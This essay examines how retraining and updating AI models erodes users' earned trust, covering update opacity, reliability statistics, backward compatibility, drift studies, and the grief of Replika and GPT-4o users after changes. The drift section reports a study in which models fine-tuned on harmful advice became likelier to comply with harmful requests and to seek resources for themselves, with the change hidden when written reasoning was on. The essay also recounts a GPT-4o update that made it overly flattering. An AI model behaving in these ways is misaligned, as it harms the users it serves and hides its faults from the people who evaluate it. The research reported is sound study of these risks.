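Evidence of good behaviour also doesn't explain a decision to someone who is owed an explanation. Shen notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a refusal of credit. If the invoice agent blocks an honest supplier as a likely fraud, knowing that 99.5% of the agent's decisions are correct doesn't help the supplier much. The supplier needs to know what looked suspicious so that it can correct the mistake and get paid.

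## What happens to earned trust when the model is retrained?

Suppose the agent paid a supplier's bill in March. The developer retrained the model in May, and in June the agent blocked a nearly identical bill as likely fraud. If the supplier points out that the agent paid the March bill, a list of what looked suspicious in the June bill won't explain the different decision, because the March bill had all the same features.

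Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect a model can't explain why its current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same input. The usual methods of explaining a model's decisions don't help much, since they describe only the version in use.

People can occasionally explain why a model's behavior changed without understanding how either version works. If the developer instructed the new version to block every bill with an incomplete address, that instruction explains why the supplier's bill was blocked, even though the network is as opaque as before. But if the developer retrained the model to read handwriting better and the blocked bill is a side effect, perhaps nobody can explain it.

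Developers still have good reasons to update models. Models perform worse when the data they receive no longer resemble their training data, a problem researchers call dataset shift. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital whose new record-keeping software formats the same information differently. An invoice agent has the same problem whenever suppliers redesign their bills or fraudsters change their methods.

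Retraining can fix this, but its side effects are hard to predict. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes lowered a model's overall accuracy, and training on the same data in a different order produced a substantially different model. So the June version wasn't necessarily right about the supplier just because it was newer.

Hatherley considers whether it is a double standard to worry more about software, since people change their minds too. A clerk who comes back from a course on fraud may also start blocking bills he used to pay. But the director can ask him why, and learning a little more rarely changes his judgment dramatically. The clerk also handles only one firm's bills, while an update can change how millions are treated at once. Human advice can also suffer from update opacity. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment changed often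 and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful.

### Missing, out of reach or unusable

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes three ways in which the problem can arise. Information about a change may not exist, for instance because the developer kept no copy of the March version and no log of its changes. It may exist but be inaccessible to the user, for instance in an engineering file the director never sees or can't get before a payment is due. Or the user may receive it in a form she can't use. For example, the director can't work out which suppliers to worry about from a note that the developer "recalibrated the decision threshold."

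On this view, update opacity depends on who needs to understand the update and how much time they have. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After an update, it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The developer may have documented the change well, but a doctor with minutes to decide doesn't have time to read the documentation.

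A developer has to keep better records in the first case, share them in the second, and rewrite them in the third. A long technical report may satisfy an auditor without helping the director.

### How much of the old record still counts

The director has 300 clean payments, all made by the March version. One way to carry them over is to count each as only a share *w* of a success for the new version. If the retraining changed nothing that matters, *w* is 1, and if the new version is a stranger to her, *w* is 0. Laplace's formula then gives the expected success rate as

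(1 + 300*w*) / (2 + 300*w*).

This stays above the agent's threshold of 0.99 only if 300*w* is greater than 98, so *w* has to exceed about 0.33.

| Share of the record that counts (*w*) | Expected success rate | New clean payments needed to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.984 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 68 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 98 |

At 300 bills a month, even a stranger can make up the difference in about ten days. A cautious director who wants to rule out bad luck needs the equivalent of 300 clean payments. If a third of the old record counts, she has to wait nearly three weeks for another 200.

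It takes much longer to become confident about rare disasters. With a spending limit of $5,000, she needed 1,500 clean payments, or five months, before she could be confident that disasters wouldn't cancel the savings. If the developer retrains the model every three months and little of the record carries over, she will never have a long enough record to be confident of that.

Nobody knows the value of *w* in this calculation, and a single number is too crude. After an update to how the agent handles foreign currencies, for example, most of its record on domestic bills may still apply, but almost none of its record on foreign ones.

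### A version thought to be better

The developer will usually say that the new version is an improvement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the director therefore starts with at least as much confidence in the new version as she had in the old one, she can become overconfident once she adds new evidence, even if she is certain that the new version is no worse.

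For example, suppose she thinks the old agent was equally likely to be perfect or to get 10% of payments wrong. Retraining would have left a perfect agent perfect and cut a bad agent's error rate to 1%, so the new version can't be worse. The new version then makes 100 payments without an error. If she starts from her opinion of the old agent, she will reason that an agent with a 10% error rate would almost certainly have made a mistake by now, and put the expected error rate at about 0.0003%. But an agent with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making 100 payments without an error, so the correct figure is about 0.27%, a thousand times higher.

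The improvement has turned a bad agent, which a short test would expose, into a mediocre one that often passes.

These numbers exaggerate the effect. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average. Compared with the worst case, the shortcut is then about 5% too optimistic after 1,000 tests without a failure, and too optimistic by a factor of about three after 100,000.

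Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is only 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and only 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, she should expect the new system to fail 11% of the time. Ten tests without a failure lower that to 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to about 0.1%. A few tests of the new system are therefore very valuable, even to an assessor who already thinks well of it.

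The director couldn't start from such a strong position, because from 300 clean payments alone she can be only about 26% sure that the old version erred less than once in 1,000 payments. The method also comes from safety systems, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor, where assuming the worst makes more sense than it does for most invoices.

### A more accurate agent with more hidden errors

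An update can make the agent more accurate but leave the firm worse off. Suppose the firm receives 800 routine bills and 200 unusual ones. The director has learned that the old version always gets routine bills right but is very unreliable on unusual ones, so she checks only the unusual ones. Assume her checks catch every error.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine bills right (of 800) | 800 | 760 |
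| Unusual bills right (of 200) | 100 | 180 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Errors she catches | 100 | 20 |
| Errors nobody catches | 0 | 40 |

The 40 undetected errors cost the firm $990 each, or $39,600 in total. But the update looks like a success to the director, because she now corrects 20 bills instead of 100. If she began to trust the agent more and checked fewer unusual bills, the firm would lose even more.

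The new version is right on 95% of routine bills and 90% of unusual ones, both below her threshold of 99%, so she couldn't solve the problem by checking the routine bills instead. She has to check every bill until the developer fixes the routine errors.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether updates of this kind hurt the people who work with the AI in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin judged whether an object was defective. A worker who accepted the judgment gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead have the object checked perfectly, but earned nothing for that round.

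With these payoffs, the threshold for accepting Marvin's judgment is 16/20, or 80%, and Marvin was right exactly 80% of the time. Workers could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, but for some workers it also began making new kinds of errors.

Workers did better after the update unless it introduced new errors. In that case, they did worse at first than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the updated model's weaknesses, but their results then recovered.

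A worker who knew Marvin's weaknesses perfectly earned an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update. If all of Marvin's errors then moved to objects she had learned to trust, and she carried on as before, she would earn 0.2 cents a round. Once she learned the new pattern, she would earn 3.4 cents.

The workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well, and the errors followed simple patterns of shape and colour. A director who hears about a wrong payment three months later would take much longer to adjust, and might never work out the pattern.

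### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues also propose measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

Researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid debts and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the new models got 24% to 60% of the old ones' correct cases wrong (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an extreme upgrade, so we can probably infer little from these scores about a routine update to a modern product.

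For the invoice agent, the score is between 0.93 and 0.96, depending on which unusual bills the new version gets wrong. The score would also be 0.96 if the new version still got every routine bill right and failed on 40 of the unusual bills the old one had handled correctly, and the director would catch all of those errors. Readers can't tell from a single score whether the new errors are in cases the user still checks.

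Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish an update that is compatible for everyone from one that is compatible with a particular user's habits. The director needs the second kind, though the developer may have thousands of customers with different habits.

### Measured changes in deployed models

Researchers call a change in a deployed model's behaviour over time "drift", though the change can be sudden. A model with fixed parameters and settings doesn't drift on its own. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores moved in steps. On one reading test, its score fell from 58 to 48 between March and April 2023. Results then held fairly steady until another jump between June and July. This pattern fits a few unannounced updates.

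The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. GPT-4 also became better at questions that required combining several facts, and less willing to answer sensitive questions.

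Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. On a question with two possible answers, 51% is about what random guessing would achieve. A model that used to favour one answer and now favours the other can show a large change in its score even if it could never do the mathematics. The objection matters to anyone asking whether models are getting worse, but it is less reassuring to a user who had built a routine around the old answers.

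Those models are obsolete, but the problem remains. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds over 20 turns to someone who seems to be sinking into delusion. They report that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour completely reversed between two tests of the same model name, run two months apart in 2025 through OpenAI's interface for programmers. The earlier figures came from a separate automated test, SpiralBench, so differences in method could account for some of the reversal.

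Models also give different answers when nothing has changed. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Kaplan criticizes drift studies, including theirs and Kirgis's, for not reporting how small a change they could have detected. If a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the change may be real or it may be noise. He recommends comparing a model with itself first.

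Kaplan then deliberately created drift by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made both models more likely to comply with harmful requests and to favour options that increased their own resources. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have hidden it, much as a rise from 90% to 94% hides the invoice agent's new routine errors.

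One of the models could reason in writing before answering. When it did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. If this holds for larger models and ordinary updates, which Kaplan didn't test, a firm could approve an update and discover its effects months later, when someone shortens the agent's reasoning to save money.

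### Learning from mistakes

Retraining can also raise trust. People may abandon an algorithm after seeing it err because they doubt it can learn. In *How to Overcome Algorithm Aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio report experiments in which people became more willing to use an algorithm's advice when they learned that it could improve from its mistakes. These people saw a changed algorithm more as an improved version of the one they knew than as an unfamiliar one.

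Retraining can justify more trust in an agent. Suppose the agent has made 300 correct payments and 5 wrong ones, all 5 to suppliers with foreign banks. Laplace's formula gives an expected success rate of 301/307, or 98%, and the director would need another 293 clean payments to reach 99%. If the developer finds the fault and retrains the model so that it would now get those 5 right, and nothing else changes, the director can count them as successes. The expected rate then rises to 306/307, or 99.7%, without any new payments.

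The difficult part is "nothing else changes". The director can at least run the 5 failed bills again, along with other foreign bills in case the model has merely memorised those 5. She should also run bills that the agent used to get right.

With most AI products, the developer decides whether to use a mistake in the next round of training. The director may report an error, see a new version announced a month later, and assume the two are connected. Hatherley warns that users may defer to an updated system just because it is the latest one. Reich and colleagues' experiments suggest that people trust a system more when they think it learns, but they don't show that people can tell whether an update fixed their problem.

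### Keeping the old version

The simplest remedy is to keep the same model, and some providers let customers choose a fixed version. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a blog post from August 2026, Anthropic treats its numbered versions as frozen and gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires one. The post says that OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names instead stand for levels of capability, and OpenAI can change the model behind each name. Since providers can revise such policies, a customer who depends on one should have it in her contract.

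The whole record of a frozen version stays relevant, but the version doesn't stay in service for long. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after its release. The post cites an estimate that models now stay in service for 6 to 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months previously. The director's five-month wait for evidence about disasters would take up roughly 40% to 80% of that time.

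Freezing a version also has drawbacks. The bills keep changing even if the agent doesn't, so its old record gradually becomes a worse guide to new work. The firm also misses fixes for known faults, and when the version is finally retired, the firm may have to adjust to several updates' worth of changes at once.

A product can also change while its model stays the same, because the developer can revise the agent's standing instructions or the tools it uses. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. They assumed, based on OpenAI's documentation, that both used the same underlying model.

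### Training for compatibility

A developer can instead train the new version to preserve the old one's successes. Ordinary training penalises every error by the same rule. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of the study with Marvin, proposes an extra penalty for new errors. The quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

*total loss* = *ordinary loss* + *λ* × *loss on cases the old version got right*.

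If *λ* is 0, the developer ignores the old version. If it is 1, an error on a bill that the old version handled correctly counts double. Errors on bills that the old version got wrong get no extra weight, so the new version is not penalized for correcting the old one's mistakes.

In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains required larger losses. For the invoice agent, a larger loss might still be worthwhile. A version that got all 800 routine bills and 120 of the unusual ones right would be 92% accurate, two percentage points below the version in the table, but would leave no undetected errors.

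The developer has to know which of the old answers were right, and sometimes nobody does. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which doctors have no agreed definition or test. Customers also differ in what they want preserved. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), one method of fitting updates to individual users improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

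These methods come from work on small classifiers. It is much harder to say what counted as a success for the old version, and whether the new version has preserved it, when an agent's task takes several steps, such as reading email, writing to suppliers and making payments.

### Telling users what changed

Hatherley suggests that developers issue update cards, short notes on how a new version's performance and known weaknesses differ from the old one's. If a developer updates its product every other day, nobody will keep up with the cards. Even a careful card describes the model only in general, so the director may still not know why the new version gave a different answer on this supplier's bill.

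Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes that exceed a threshold. The developer measures several aspects of the system when it goes into service, measures them again after each update, and adds up the differences. If the total exceeds the threshold set for that use, the developer has to tell the people affected.

Whether the director is warned depends on what the developer measures. Suppose the developer warns her when the measured changes total more than 5 percentage points. If it tracks only overall accuracy, the invoice agent went from 90% to 94%, a change of 4 points, and she gets no warning. If it tracks routine and unusual bills separately, accuracy changed by 5 points on routine bills and 40 on unusual ones, a total of 45, and she gets a warning.

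But nearly all of that total comes from an improvement. An update that lowered accuracy on routine bills from 100% to 95% and didn't change accuracy on unusual bills would cause the same 40 undetected errors, yet it would score exactly 5, which is within the limit. Ferrario and Hatherley allow developers to weight deteriorations more heavily than improvements, which seems essential for this agent.

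In Ferrario and Hatherley's hypothetical stroke example, a short banner on the doctor's screen says that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with details one tap away. Auditors get a fuller record. These notices also support accountability. Without them, a doctor might rely on the system four days after an update and fail to transfer a patient who should be moved. The developer could show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital could show that it had trained its staff, but nobody could show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such notices improve decisions.

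### Retesting

The director can learn a good deal about the new version without the developer's help by reusing most of her record of the old one. She has already checked 300 bills against the suppliers' records, so it takes little work to run them through the new version in a test account and compare the answers. If the new version gets 5% of routine bills wrong, testing 60 routine bills gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

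Running the bills through the old version a second time also helps, if it is still available. If the old version gives different answers on 3 bills in 100 the second time, she shouldn't be alarmed that the new version's answers differ from the old one's on 3. She should also use the same settings as in real work, including the length of the agent's reasoning.

A fault that affects one payment in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not showing up in 300 bills. Old bills can't show how the agent handles new kinds of bill, and their dates might change its answers if it treats the bills as long overdue. If the developer trains on its customers' corrected bills, the new version may already have seen the right answers.

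With 60 days' notice and access to the new version from the start, she could run both versions side by side on about 600 live bills and let only the old one pay them. Repeating this would be expensive if the developer updated the product every week. The developer's own tests can't replace the comparison because they measure how well the model does by itself, not alongside a director who checks only unusual bills.

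### Legal rules on changes

The law mostly deals with whether a changed system still meets legal requirements. Under the EU AI Act, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, a provider must have a high-risk system reassessed if it changes the system's intended purpose or makes a change that affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't require reassessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

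The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical software that uses machine learning submit a plan setting out which changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Manufacturers can then correct faults without a full new review each time, and they have to think about testing before they have a new version to sell. However, the regulator has to judge changes nobody has made yet, and it may block useful updates if the plan is too narrow or allow almost any change if the plan is too broad.

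Neither approach covers changes that stay within the rules but make what users have learned about the system less reliable. The stroke system's update, for example, improved its overall performance and needed no new assessment.

Older rules have the same gap. Littlewood and colleagues mention the FDA's simplified approval for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and a French requirement that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe overall. An invoice agent that goes from 90% to 94% would easily pass such a test despite its undetected errors.

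Paying invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act in any case. The director would have to negotiate for notice of updates, separate results for routine and unusual bills, and the right to stay on the old version while she tests the new one.

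## How do people react when an AI they depend on is changed?

With notice and a test account, the director can see how an update affects her invoices before it costs her anything. People who talk to an AI companion every evening rarely get either. A test account wouldn't help them much, because they are afraid of losing a particular companion, and a better one may not make up for it.

### Replika in February 2023

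Replika is an app in which people can talk to an AI companion as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

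On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for all users without warning. Replika companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let users who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version.

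De Freitas and colleagues collected the 12,793 posts made on Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify each as positive, negative or neutral.

| Average per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93.09 | 373.88 |
| Negative posts | 22.88 | 140.88 |
| Positive posts | 24.00 | 60.12 |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but total posts rose fourfold, so shares are a better guide to the forum's mood. Negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of the total, and positive ones fell from about 26% to 16%. Even some of the positive posts were jokes about the companions' odd behaviour or fond memories of how the companions used to be.

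The researchers checked whether something similar happens every February. In 2022, the average daily share of negative posts fell by 1 percentage point over the same weeks, whereas in 2023 it rose by 11. The share also fell by 4 points after another update, Ask Replika, in June 2023. So the forum didn't turn negative every winter or after every update. But these comparisons can't rule out that the uproar attracted angry people who seldom posted before, which would raise the negative share even if the regulars felt no worse.

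Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the software's counts of particular emotions are rough. But in 40 of the 100, users linked their sadness to having lost their Replika altogether, although the app still worked and the companion kept its name.

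### The same companion or a new one

De Freitas and colleagues explain this reaction by perceived identity continuity, a user's sense that the companion is still the one she knew. They draw on research showing that people rely more on moral character and personality than on memory when judging whether someone is still the same person. A man with dementia who forgets his daughter's name but stays gentle may still seem like himself to her, while one who remembers everything but turns cruel may not. When a companion suddenly rejects its user, the change is in the traits that count most in this judgment.

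To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion the same or made it cold and uninterested in them. Some also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Can return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.48 | 16.15 |
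| Companion turns cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning was still far higher than for an unchanged companion. When the companion hadn't changed, the option increased mourning by about 8 points. The researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference. Developers who offer this option after every minor update to reassure users might therefore worry some of them.

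In another experiment, 302 users imagined that their companion had improved or stayed the same. Expected mourning was 14 points if nothing had changed, 21 if the companion understood language better, and 40 if it could now talk to over 8,000 people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups that imagined a change agreed that the app had become more capable. The 40-point result is weak evidence about improvements in general, since most people would be upset to learn that their partner loved 600 others. The 21-point result is more informative, and suggests that a plain improvement causes only slight grief. In both experiments, however, people were predicting their feelings about something that hadn't happened.

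### GPT-4o, from rollback to retirement

Replika sells companionship, but people can also become attached to a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses OpenAI's announcements and release records to trace what happened to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable |
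| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| Later in August 2025 | OpenAI brings GPT-4o back after protests |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models when a conversation turns emotional, whichever model the user chose |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read all of them. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o as a tool. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment, and 6% expressed both. Another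 user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these separate complaints into a collective protest. The language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, appeared in 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice and 52% of posts that described the change in words like "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern.

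The 52% figure is weaker support than it looks, because it represents 16 posts out of 31, and some of those may have come from the same accounts. People who write "forced" are also likely to write "rights", since both words are common in protest, so the pattern doesn't show what made them protest. Lai treats the sharp rise as suggestive and the link as an association.

Wu followed the protest for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by topic, reason and demand. It classified 22,879 posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons per post.

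| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 36.73% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.60% |
| Users' rights | 29.25% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.18% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.19% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.35% |

The top category is broader than trust as defined in 1995. It also covers emotional support, a feeling of safety and grief at losing a relationship, so it would include a user who found GPT-4o comforting but never relied on it for anything important. Since most posts gave no reason, the 36.73% amounts to about 15% of all posts clear enough to classify.

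The sorting is provisional too. Wu has checked only the reasons so far, on a sample of 200 posts. For trust and relational continuity, one human reader agreed moderately well with the majority vote of five language models (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Who posts and who doesn't

People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had little reason to post under #keep4o. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each, so a few very active users could shift the percentages. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues cite. Samples like these can show how some people describe their grief for an AI, but not how common that grief is among users.

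Landes, in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, describes a later study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major changes to Replika and ChatGPT. Negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. These figures are second-hand, since Landes takes them from the Harvard Gazette, where Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reported on a new study of users who grieve after a personality update. The Replika figure after the update matches the 38% in the earlier data, but the starting figure is about half the earlier one, so the size of the rise probably depends on which posts researchers count and how they classify them.

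Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 Replika posts and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps, according to Tribuna do Paraná's Portuguese-language report *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. Users who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable. Those who saw the companion as capable of emotion tended to have better well-being but also to feel more vulnerable, which was associated with worse well-being.

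These users may have trusted the companion, in the 1995 sense, without accepting that the company could change it. The survey can't establish causation, because anxious people may both feel more vulnerable and think more about what the company could do.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (March 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o and on two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

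| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but gave riskier advice. In one script, a 17-year-old talks about self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

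Keeman and Keeman's test can't support their conclusion that users misdiagnosed what had changed. It didn't include the full GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The researchers accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, which may not have provided the version that ChatGPT users knew. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later ChatGPT version, and that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores. Average scores were near 9 out of 10, so the system may also be too lenient to distinguish a warm reply from a merely polite one.

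Even a perfect empathy test would not measure part of the complaint, which is the loss of a particular companion. A successor could match GPT-4o's empathy exactly and still seem like a stranger to someone who had spent a year with GPT-4o. Its jokes, its phrasing and the details it responded to would be different.

### How these relationships end

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, February 2026) analyzes about 800 posts from five Reddit forums. It covers companions that changed or disappeared and companions that users chose to give up.

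Many of these users distinguished between their companion and the company's software. One wrote that a companion had "started on GPT" and was now running on another service. On this view, an update traps or injures the companion more than it changes it, and the company is to blame. Rui's user took the opposite view, that Rui couldn't exist without GPT-4o. People evidently disagree about what makes a companion the same one, and an update that some users see as an obstacle can seem like a death to others.

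Users who thought they had lost their companion for good tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who thought they could get it back kept trying, for instance by feeding old conversations into the new version. One user described doing this repeatedly, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called it an addiction. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) treats recovering a lost companion as a regular task in such relationships, alongside creating and maintaining it.

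The experiment in which a way back reduced mourning offered a certain, official one, while the users who kept trying could only hope the next attempt would work. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. A company may spare people those attempts by restoring the old version, but may prolong them by only hinting that it will. The forum evidence is also skewed, because people who have accepted a loss probably stop posting about it, and people who can't let go may be more inclined to believe the loss is reversible in the first place.

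Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that users who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. They propose that developers design endings in advance, for example by making clear from the start that a companion has a limited lifespan. They made mock-ups of such endings but don't report testing whether they reduce grief.

### Three different losses

When a company changes an AI, its users can lose a way of working, an attachment or their confidence in the company. These losses need different remedies, though researchers and users often treat them as the same.

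Someone who has lost a way of working can usually say what is missing. The creative professional had learned which requests GPT-4o handled well and built a business routine around them. A replacement that did the same job would make up for the loss, except for the time spent learning to use it. The director loses something similar when the invoice agent is retrained and her knowledge of its weak spots goes out of date.

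An attachment is harder to replace. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard lists four signs of attachment that psychologists look for: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort, and drawing enough security from the other to face the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. A better model doesn't make up for losing the old one, because the user wants the one she had. Restoring the old version might help. Otherwise, she may need a chance to say goodbye, which one of Lai's posters regretted not having.

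Confidence in the company can disappear even if the old version comes back. Suppose the invoice agent's developer withdraws it without notice on Monday and restores it on Friday. The director has her working method back, but she knows she could lose it overnight. If replacing it in a hurry would cost her $3,000, and she thinks there is a 25% chance of another sudden withdrawal this year, her expected loss for the year is $750. A contract that guarantees notice would reduce that risk more than an apology, which does little on its own.

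Wu's data suggest that this third loss mattered a great deal in the GPT-4o protest. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only about 1% they asked for compensation or another specific remedy. By August 2025 users had seen OpenAI remove the model and bring it back, and some of those who kept using it must have wondered how long it would stay.

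These reactions also bear on whether people can feel betrayed by software. Many of the posters Lai studied mourned GPT-4o as a friend, but they accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of cruelty. This fits Ryan's view that only the people behind an AI can betray anyone. Ryan's view fits the Replika update less well, because the companion itself seemed to reject its users.

Users often describe more than one kind of loss. Of the posts in Wu's collection that valued GPT-4o for personalised support or shared history, 63% also cited trust and relational continuity. A novelist who has drafted three books with the same model, for example, may be unsure whether she misses it as a tool or as a colleague.

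### Is the attachment the problem?

Some people think the mistake was letting users become so attached. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry says that chatbots always take the user's side, while a good friend sometimes tells her to get out of bed or apologise. If Perry is right, some of what people missed in GPT-4o may have been a fault. The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how easily friendliness can become flattery.

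In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or a single day. The two-week group ended up slightly less lonely, and still was two weeks after going back to AI. They also spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the AI. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so depending on AI as a tool can also displace human company.

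But on the same Harvard Gazette podcast, De Freitas says that people feel less lonely right after talking to a caring chatbot, though the relief is temporary. Both findings could be true, just as a snack can relieve hunger but spoil dinner. Zhao and colleagues' participants also knew that they would get their AI back after two weeks, so their experience is weak evidence of how people react to losing a companion permanently and without warning.

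The case for continuity begins with how companies made money from users' attachment. Replika charged $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, for benefits that included making the companion a partner or spouse. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the features that keep customers engaged also make them vulnerable. A company that earns money from an attachment can hardly treat that attachment as the user's private mistake when it wants to change the product.

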